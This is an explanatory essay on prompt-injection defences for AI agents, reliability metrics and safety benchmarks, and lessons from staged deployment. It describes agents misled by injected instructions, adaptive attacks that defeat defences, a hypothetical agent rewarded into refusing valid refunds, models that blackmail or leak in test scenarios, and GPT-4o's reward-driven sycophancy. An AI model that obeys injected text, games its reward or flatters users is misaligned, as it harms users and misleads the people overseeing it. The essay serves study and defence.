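David C passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An airline wouldn't let a stranger who emails it issue refunds, so an agent that has read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. It could look up the flight and draft a refund for an employee to approve. This is good protection, but the airline loses the automation it wanted.

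Asking the user before important actions is a milder restriction. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which lists actions that need approval, such as purchases and certain messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy cut the older GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks didn't fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). Those tests mostly concern an agent's own misjudgments. If the model alone decides when to ask, the policy is weaker against an attacker than these figures suggest, because an attacker who has fooled the model may also persuade it that it already has approval.

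### Measuring protection and its cost

An agent that refuses every task is perfectly secure, so a security test has to measure usefulness as well. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced a benchmark that does this with three measures:

- **Utility without attack** is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
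- **Attack success rate** is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated office, workplace chat, travel and banking software. Pairing them with attackers' goals gives 629 attack cases. Ordinary software then checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent carried out the user's task or the attacker's goal. AgentDojo doesn't use an AI judge for this because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

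The last two measures needn't add up to 100%. Suppose that, out of 100 attack cases, the agent completes the user's task properly in 60, carries out the attack in 10, and gets confused and does neither in 30. The attack success rate is 10%, but an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the airline's service has succeeded in 40 cases.

In 2024, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in under 25% of cases, and a separate attack detector lowered that to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this isn't very surprising, because a weak model often fails to carry out the attacker's instructions even when it attempts them. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence, as can a high consistency score. The pattern no longer holds in general, since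 GPT-6 Astra is both more capable and harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### CaMeL, a defence by design

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL. The system is designed for a model that can be fooled, and it separates the plan from the data. One model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only return items such as a date or an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each item with its origin and who may see it, and checks the labels before every action.

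Suppose an employee asks the agent to send Friday's itinerary to the address in Dora's latest email. The program finds the email, extracts the address, fetches the itinerary and sends it. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the company's contracts, that instruction has no effect, because no step in the program touches the contracts. The email could still supply a false address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an email, so it can block the message or ask the employee, depending on the company's rules.

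The system guarantees that outside text can't add an action to the plan and that labelled information can't go where the rules forbid. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so repeated attempts don't weaken it.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop, but used nearly three times as many tokens. At the same success rates, an airline with 1,000 requests a day would have to pass another 70 to its staff and pay much more for computing. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent that handles refunds.

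CaMeL leaves some problems unsolved. It doesn't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, which can do harm if a person acts on it. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two indirect ways for information to leak out. And in some tasks the next step depends on outside text, as when a user asks the agent to read an email and add any meeting in it to the calendar. CaMeL then has to ask the user for approval, and people who get too many of these requests start approving them without reading them.

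Planning everything in advance also suits AgentDojo unusually well. According to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which do. The material the agent reads also contains instructions it ought to follow, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, they got these results:

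| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 (detects and discards attacks) | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| DRIFT (plans ahead, then reviews departures) | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| Progent (checks each action against rules) | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

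CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. PromptGuard2 appears harmless when there is no attack, but when it finds an injection, it discards the whole document, including whatever the user needed from it. Progent had done well on AgentDojo, but with more tools to manage, it tended to block useful ones, and these mistakes accumulated over long tasks.

CaMeL's score of zero is a worst case. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that defeat a fixed plan, and they told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which is what CaMeL usually does when an action has to depend on outside text. They also used GPT-4o, which is an old model. An airline whose requests mostly follow set procedures might lose as little usefulness as CaMeL did on AgentDojo, while a personal assistant that deals with unfamiliar websites might lose nearly all of it.

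### Attackers who adapt

Most published tests use attacks that researchers wrote before they saw the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

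Later tests show a similar effect, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, averaged over several defences of a small model, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held through 15,000 attacks used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it. Such checks can work well when the secrets have a known form, but they would have more trouble catching a paraphrase of a confidential business plan.

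Defences that restrict actions have had much less of this testing. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, with a small open model as the agent. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers concede that their attack may have been weak, since disguising it from Progent seems to have made it less persuasive to the agent. They also work for a company building this type of security tool. In their test, Progent reduced utility under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

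### Attack success rates in late 2026

Developers now publish attack success rates in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. The rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
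| | Operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Narisetty and colleagues and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, both citing Anthropic. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, also runs public competitions. A paper describing a large one (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

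Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Attacks therefore seem to succeed quickly in some situations and to fail in others after almost any number of attempts. A company can use this difference, for example by letting an agent write code but not operate a computer's screen and mouse, where Opus 4.6 was much weaker. Attackers can also use it by concentrating on those situations where attacks succeed quickly.

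GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is a large improvement, but the test used fixed attacks from competitions held in April 2026 or earlier, months before the model's release. An attacker who adapted to Astra would probably do better. In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance per attempt rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its previous level, compared with about a third on Gray Swan's attacks. One likely reason for the larger drop is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in its internal tests.

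Even a 0.21% failure rate would give an attacker an 88% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. These percentages don't measure a real company's chance of a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about the earlier model's results. That chance also depends on how often anyone attacks, what the agent can reach and whether somebody notices. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

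### How much security a useful agent needs

Some people regard security as a precondition of useful agents. In the request for advice that the Princeton researchers were answering, the US government warned that agents' security problems could "lessen their utility" and hold back adoption. The jobs people most want to hand over, such as dealing with email, shopping and paying bills, involve private data, text from strangers and the power to act. If an agent can't be trusted with all three, its owner must take away a permission or watch it work. A more capable model doesn't change that, and may even increase the potential harm, because people give capable agents more access.

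The opposing view is that many valuable uses need little security because their exposure is small. A mathematician looking for a proof gives the model nothing worth stealing and no power to do damage. A programmer can run a coding agent on a machine with no internet connection and review its changes before using them. Princeton University attributes the wide adoption of coding assistants to this kind of review, which made up for the assistants' imperfect reliability.

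Some experimental evidence supports this view. In the Progent study, the undefended agent never carried out an attack during the office tasks. When asked to summarise a day's appointments, it read an instruction injected into a calendar entry, ignored it and gave the summary. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that small agents tend to resist injection on tasks that only involve reading. But they used only eight office tasks, and the model could achieve only three of the six attack goals even when asked directly.

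Exposure is also easy to underestimate. A company's sales records may contain comments from customers, and a programmer's project usually includes code written by strangers. An agent that began by summarising messages may later get permission to answer them, without anyone reconsidering the risk.

Which view is right for a given agent depends partly on how attackers behave. Suppose an agent saves an airline $2 on each of 1,000 emails a day, or $2,000 a day. If one malicious email arrives every ten days, has a 0.5% chance of working and would cost the airline $100,000, the expected loss is $50 a day, and the agent is well worth using. Once more attackers learn of the weakness and 100 such emails arrive every day, the expected loss is $50,000 a day. The airline could cut this to $50 a day by capping the loss from any one email at $100, but its staff would then have to handle every larger refund.

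## Whether reliability is part of capability or of safety

An airline that switches to a more reliable AI agent gets more work done and gives fewer customers the wrong refund. The first benefit sounds like capability and the second like safety. The label affects who pays for work on reliability. If reliability is part of capability, developers already have a commercial reason to improve it. If it is part of safety, they can count what they spend on making products dependable as safety spending.

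### What people can count on a system to do

The argument that reliability belongs to capability has two premises:

1. A system's practical capability is what people can count on it to bring about.
2. People can't count on a system to do a task if it fails in ways nobody can foresee.

If both are true, reliability is part of capability, because a system that fails unpredictably lacks the practical capability to do the task, however high its average success rate.

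The first premise matches how employers talk, since they wouldn't call someone a capable pilot for landing a plane once in a simulator. But people also say that an athlete can run a four-minute mile if she has done it once. The premise relies on one ordinary meaning of "can", and anyone who prefers the other may reject it.

It also makes capability depend on more than the model. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) compares weak, medium and strong agents with a baseline context (the instructions and information an agent works from) and with a carefully engineered one. In the baseline context, 49.8% of the medium agents' turns had a defect, against 49.0% for the strong agents. With the engineered context, the rates were 0.5% and 0.8%. On the first premise, a medium agent with good context is therefore far more capable than a strong agent without it. That is a sensible thing for a buyer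 to say but an odd way to compare two models. (Weak agents still had defects in 52% of their turns with the engineered context, so the model matters too.)

The second premise is too strong. The airline can't count on an erratic agent with a 90% success rate to handle any particular request, but it can count on the agent to handle about 900 requests out of 1,000. A predictable overall success rate is enough for a designer who wants ten good sketches and can ask for a hundred. People also count on things that fail unpredictably but very rarely, such as lifts. The premise holds when somebody needs each result to be right and the failure rate is higher than they can tolerate.

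With that restriction, the argument works well for consistency and robustness, which directly affect whether a task gets done. It works less well for predictability, because a warning doesn't make an agent succeed more often, though it helps the airline see which tasks to hand over. The argument hardly applies to severity. Two agents that complete the same 90% of bookings are equally dependable at booking flights, even if one stops when it gets stuck and the other deletes the customer's record.

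### What a system can do at all

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) takes the rival view that a system has a capability if it can do the task at all, and that reliability is a separate matter. It uses results from 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 of the model-task pairs, about 22%, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. The paper classes these as reliability failures because neither the model nor the task changed between runs. It argues that they call for tighter control over what agents do during a task, whereas capability failures call for better models.

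The remedies can overlap, because a better model may also turn occasional success into regular success. Three runs are too few to establish whether a model can do a task. A model with a 10% chance of success on each run would fail all three 73% of the time and appear to lack the ability.

People who test models for dangerous abilities need this second sense, because one success may be enough to cause harm. If a model writes a working cyberattack in 2% of attempts, an attacker who can test each program has a 95% chance of getting a working one within 150 attempts, even though no company would use such an unreliable model for programming. An evaluator who reported that the model fails 98% of the time would greatly understate the danger.

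Such evaluators also have to allow for abilities that their set-up fails to bring out. Before its main tests, METR tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Otherwise, someone with a better scaffold might later get the model to do what it had seemed unable to do.

Reliability sometimes matters even for dangerous tasks. A person following a model's instructions for making a toxic chemical may be unable to tell a right step from a wrong one, and may not survive many attempts. Testing whether a model can ever do a task is therefore a cautious way to estimate danger, and it overestimates some dangers.

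An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release wants to know what somebody could achieve with it (pass@k), while an airline deciding whether to let the model handle refunds wants to know what it will do every time (pass^k). Both can use the word "capability", but anyone reporting a score should say which of the two it measures.

### Whether capable models will be reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues consider an objection to their own work, that there may be little point in measuring reliability separately if it comes with capability. A model that gets every task right is perfectly consistent, and it can correctly express complete confidence every time. They compare this with fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors can't make more errors for one group than for another.

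They reply that the argument is correct only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that on realistic tests, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same score can differ in whether they fail the same tasks each time.

The reply somewhat overstates the gap. An airline's refunds don't get harder when researchers write harder tests, so a model can become nearly perfect at a particular job while researchers are still finding other tasks it can't do. High accuracy also guarantees some consistency, even when it is well short of perfect. If an agent's average success rate a is at least one half, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.25 at a success rate of 75%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

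But this guarantee covers only repeated runs of the same tasks. An agent with 99% accuracy on a test could still do badly when customers reword their requests, and the formula does not limit the damage from the other 1%.

The evidence on whether reliability is improving seems to conflict. The Princeton reliability scores have risen only slightly in two years, while METR's 80% time horizons have grown about as fast as its 50% horizons.

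Both findings can be true, because the Princeton group designed its metrics to be independent of accuracy. Here are two hypothetical agents, each tested many times on the same 100 tasks:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always passes | 30 | 75 |
| Tasks it passes half the time | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks it always fails | 50 | 5 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Failures per 100 attempts | 60 | 15 |

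The newer agent fails a quarter as often, and a user can count on it for two and a half times as many tasks. But its consistency score is no higher, because it is still erratic on 20 tasks. The score is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the agent has improved on those 20 tasks, but a customer could wrongly take it to mean that the newer agent is no more dependable.

METR's results contain a similar flat measure, the ratio between agents' 50% and 80% horizons. If both horizons grow at the same rate, this ratio stays the same, so agents aren't closing the relative gap between what they can do half the time and what they can do four times out of five. Their success rate on any given task still rises.

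Some studies find that more capable models also recover better from problems. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) examines agents that use "skills", packages of instructions and code, in which the instructions don't match what the code does. A DeepSeek model, the most capable of the three tested, recovered in 56% of the runs where it encountered a mismatch, compared with 27% for a Claude Haiku model and 22% for a Qwen model. It failed by following the faulty instructions 18 times, compared with 44 for Haiku and 35 for Qwen. The most common cause was a skill whose instructions described a feature its code didn't have. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the objection.

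The objection is right that capability tends to reduce the number of failures, but capability alone may not make a model reliable enough for a particular job. Even at 99% accuracy, the airline still has ten failures in every 1,000 requests.

### Whether work on reliability is work on safety

The argument for counting reliability as safety is that safety work reduces the harm AI systems do, and unreliable systems do harm by accident, so work that makes them more reliable is safety work. If the argument is sound, developers don't have to choose between safety and profit here, because customers will pay for reliability.

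OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes a case in which safety research also made models more useful. OpenAI trained its GPT-3 models further to follow users' intentions and called the results InstructGPT. The project began as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and OpenAI says its original motive wasn't commercial. But developers who used OpenAI's models overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3. The new models kept to the task better, needed fewer examples of it in the prompt, and were less likely to produce false or harmful text.

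OpenAI noticed smaller cases too. To discourage spam, it had limited how many requests a customer could send, and the limits also helped customers control their spending. Research on models that look up information online aimed at more truthful answers, which could also make a product more valuable.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding that safety helps sell a product, and it gave no figures for developers' preferences. A bigger problem for the argument is that InstructGPT shows only that work meant to improve safety can make a product more useful. The argument requires evidence that work meant to make a product more dependable also makes it safer.

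OpenAI warned that the two will sometimes conflict. More powerful systems may take longer to evaluate and align, which delays profits. What benefits a user may also harm other people. OpenAI's example was fully automated copywriting, which helps the people who publish the text but may fill the internet with poor information.

A serious objection to counting reliability as part of safety is that it helps whoever is using the system, including people who want to harm others. A fraudster will lose fewer victims with an agent that doesn't forget its cover story halfway through a conversation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about capability: GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at nearly everything but may be less safe, because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't.

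An agent can also be consistent, robust and well calibrated while its goals conflict with what its user wants, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if an airline's developers reward an agent for closing cases quickly, it might learn to refuse every valid refund request, however the customer words it. The agent would look reliable if the airline's tests counted closed cases. A less consistent agent would pay some of these refunds, and the uneven treatment might lead somebody to investigate.

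Finally, people give reliable systems more to do and check them less. Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 requests a day and fails on 1% of them. Staff who review its work catch eight of the ten failures, so two reach customers. A new version fails on 0.1% of requests, so the airline gives it 10,000 a day and stops reviewing its work. Ten failures a day now reach customers, although the failure rate is a tenth of what it was.

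An airline could reasonably call that progress, because each customer's risk has fallen from 0.2% to 0.1%. The growth in the total matters more where a single failure could be catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early, if they treat reliability as sufficient rather than merely necessary. Reliability can still improve safety, but the benefit depends on what people do with the more reliable system.

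The argument is therefore strongest for limits on severity, which reduce harm directly. For consistency and robustness, it holds when the system has an acceptable goal, its user means no harm, and the extra reliability doesn't lead to a much larger increase in unchecked use.

### How far safety tests track capability

If models score higher on a safety test simply because they are more capable, a developer can present ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice and measured how strongly scores on existing safety tests correlate with general capability.

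The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using the weights that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on that safety test.

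| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
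| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test report its correlation with capability, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models improve.

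Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, Princeton's measure of predictability, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. The 95.5% may not apply exactly to the Princeton agents, because they rated their own finished work, while Ren and colleagues calculated the Brier score from the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers.

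A property can matter for safety even if it correlates highly with capability. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and a customer who gets the right refund doesn't care whether safety research made that possible. But if a property improves whenever developers make models bigger, improving it isn't a reason to call a developer especially careful, and researchers may do more good working on something else.

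In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Models' general knowledge correlated at 0.76 with R-Judge's main score, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records they correctly called safe. Whether a safety test tracks capability can therefore depend on how its designers score the results. The main score is also flawed because a program that called every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

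The models' safety rankings also differed from test to test. Of the 18 models that completed three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B was the best at not carrying out harmful tasks and the worst at recognising safe records. (It is a small model, and the harmful-task test gives credit for failing to finish as well as for refusing.) Wang and colleagues had seen an apparent trade-off between these two abilities in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. Small samples can easily mislead in this kind of research, and 26 models isn't a large sample either.

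One of their results goes against the idea that safety improves along with usefulness. Models with more general knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they also tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail somebody or leak information (−0.44).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 tests across 53 models and found that safety tests with the same stated subject often rank models quite differently. Results from BBQ-accuracy, a widely used test of social bias, agreed more closely with results from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias test that developers report for a commercial model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, finds that capability and safety improve only partly together.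 Safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general progress would have predicted. "Safety" in these studies covers several properties that don't vary together, so reliability is unlikely to belong to all of them.

### Systematic and random errors

The danger from an unreliable system depends partly on whether its errors are systematic or random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently.

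They ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has a lot of variance. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 to 1.

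If a model's code passes a software test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Over a set of tests, variance's share of the error is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a success on a second try. If each of the hypothetical agents' 100 tasks has one test, this share is 8% for the older agent and 33% for the newer one. The newer agent's share is higher only because it has eliminated most of its systematic errors.

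Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run. The clearest finding was that errors became more random the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Even among attempts at the same question, those with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

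Results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions, but stayed about as random or became more so on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, very small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it consistently.

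A summary of the work by Hägele and colleagues concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. Its example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Critics objected to that conclusion more than to the measurements. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that variance's share of the error doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it would be extremely good at achieving its goal. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were either as random as smaller models' errors or less random.

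In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the researchers apologised for a hastily written summary, which the team has since revised, but defended the paper. The researcher argued that a powerful model whose rare errors are random is much less worrying than one whose errors are systematic, because random bad behaviour won't add up across copies or over time. That seems right, but it compares two models with the same amount of error and doesn't establish that more capable models will be safer.

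*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that models' answers scatter more when they reason for longer. It argues that for many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support nearly any. The extra scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models.

Newer studies have found that most errors are systematic. *MortarBench* (2026) tested agents on mortgage applications, using two versions of the documents for each question. A Mistral model was 3.0 times as likely to make an error on the second version if it had made one on the first. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for a Gemini model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

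These ratios don't prove that much, because some questions are harder than others. An agent that failed half the time on a tenth of the questions and 1% of the time on the rest would have a ratio of about 12, but 57% of its errors would disappear on a second try. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) has more convincing evidence from a test in which models follow a path through an image and list eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong list 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are too many possible wrong lists for chance to explain this much agreement.

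These tasks are short, and Hägele and colleagues would also expect less random errors on short tasks. But many failures on longer tasks are repeatable too. GPT-5 always failed about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks and sometimes failed another third. If it passed the tasks in that second group about half the time, a second try would have fixed only about one failure in six. Pass-or-fail scores hide some randomness, though, because an agent that fails in a different way on every run gets the same score as one that repeats the same mistake.

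Variance and bias call for different precautions. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the bias didn't change, but the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. At that rate, averaging 32 answers removes about 97% of the variance. Averaging is of little use, however, once an agent has acted.

Systematic errors are easier to debug, but they can do more damage before anyone finds them. If 100 airlines use the same model and it misreads a new fare rule, all 100 will start overcharging customers on the same day. Random errors would affect different customers on different days.

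Hägele and colleagues separate two sources of bias. A model may fall short of the objective its developers trained it on, or that objective may differ from what they wanted. Greater capability should reduce the first kind of bias, along with the variance, but it can't correct a badly chosen objective. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend relatively more research on such objectives and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. An agent that learned to refuse refunds because its developers rewarded closed cases has the second kind of bias. Running it several times and taking the majority answer would only make it refuse more consistently.

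## How deployment experience changes safety priorities

Developers often find out they chose a bad objective only after people start using the model. The agent that learned to refuse valid refunds could pass every test its developers thought to run, but customers would notice within days. So developers treat a release partly as another test, and the results sometimes change what they worry about.

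Iterative deployment means releasing a system in stages and using what happens at each stage to set the safeguards for the next. Say the airline gives a new refund agent 50 requests a day and has staff read its records. In the second week, they find that it paid one customer twice because she had written again to ask where her money was. They switch the agent off and discover that it never checks for earlier payments. They add 200 similar follow-up messages to its tests and program the payment software to block a second refund on the same booking. Once the agent passes the tests, they give it 500 requests a day and resume reading its records.

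The airline's safety priorities change if it had been preparing mainly for fraudsters and now won't release any agent that fails the follow-up test, but not if it only fixes one fault.

A rollout stage with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. By the rule of three, if n requests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A next stage with ten times as many requests could therefore have about 30 failures (10n × 3/n), however large n was. An airline that can't afford 30 double payments needs to expand in smaller steps or cap the loss from each failure.

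### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most kinds of work, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little from earlier systems and could only practise for the jump by handling them with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in 2019, and at first withheld the full model for fear of malicious use.

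OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It believes that the best preparation for the next model is experience with the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. The argument depends on lessons from one model applying to the next, and OpenAI concedes that such lessons are useful but not definitive.

The GPT-2 episode supports staged release more than OpenAI's contrast suggests. The company published increasingly large versions during 2019 and released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that critics had demanded an immediate open release of the full model. Because a model can't be withdrawn once anyone can download it, waiting let OpenAI test whether GPT-2 was dangerous while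 it could still turn it off. Mowshowitz considers this the point of iterative deployment, and he adds that the fears look silly only in hindsight. He supports releasing today's models in stages, with proper precautions, and disagrees with OpenAI mainly about what comes later.

### GPT-3 and the misuse nobody planned for

When OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it was particularly worried about influence operations, in which a government or other group spreads propaganda while hiding its involvement. It designed its customer rules and detection systems around risks of that kind, such as misleading political content.

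By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a wide range of purposes. It hadn't foreseen some of these uses and had expected others to be rare. Its examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company changed its detection work to match the misuse it was finding.

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because people in earlier influence operations had written long articles by hand. A pilot that allowed longer texts showed that the cap made little difference to how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts that amplify misleading content were the greater danger.

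Academic safety tests didn't match the misuse either. Many used multiple-choice questions, for instance, while customers mostly used the model to write text. OpenAI built its own measures of toxic text and its own classifiers to flag material such as harassment and self-harm, then used both to improve its training data. It had filtered GPT-3's data less strictly because it saw the model as a research project rather than a product.

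OpenAI published no counts by type of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how common medical spam was compared with propaganda. Spammers are also easier to catch than a competent propaganda team, so the cases OpenAI stopped may not be typical of those that occurred. Influence operations did appear later, and OpenAI's *Research and releases*, a list of its recent safety work, includes an investigation of "false front" operations that used AI alongside traditional techniques. After GPT-3, OpenAI had good reason to start looking for spam while continuing to look for propaganda.

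### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to be fairly subtle, and didn't announce it in advance. The updated model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

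Part of the cause was a change in reinforcement learning. OpenAI combines many signals to decide which responses to reward, including whether an answer is correct, is safe, and follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

A small extra signal can reverse the ranking of two answers. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the original signals and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. With no weight on user ratings, the honest answer ranks higher. At a weight of 25% the two tie at 0.75, and at 30% the flattering answer leads by 0.76 to 0.74. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody asked for it and the honest answer still scores higher on the original signals.

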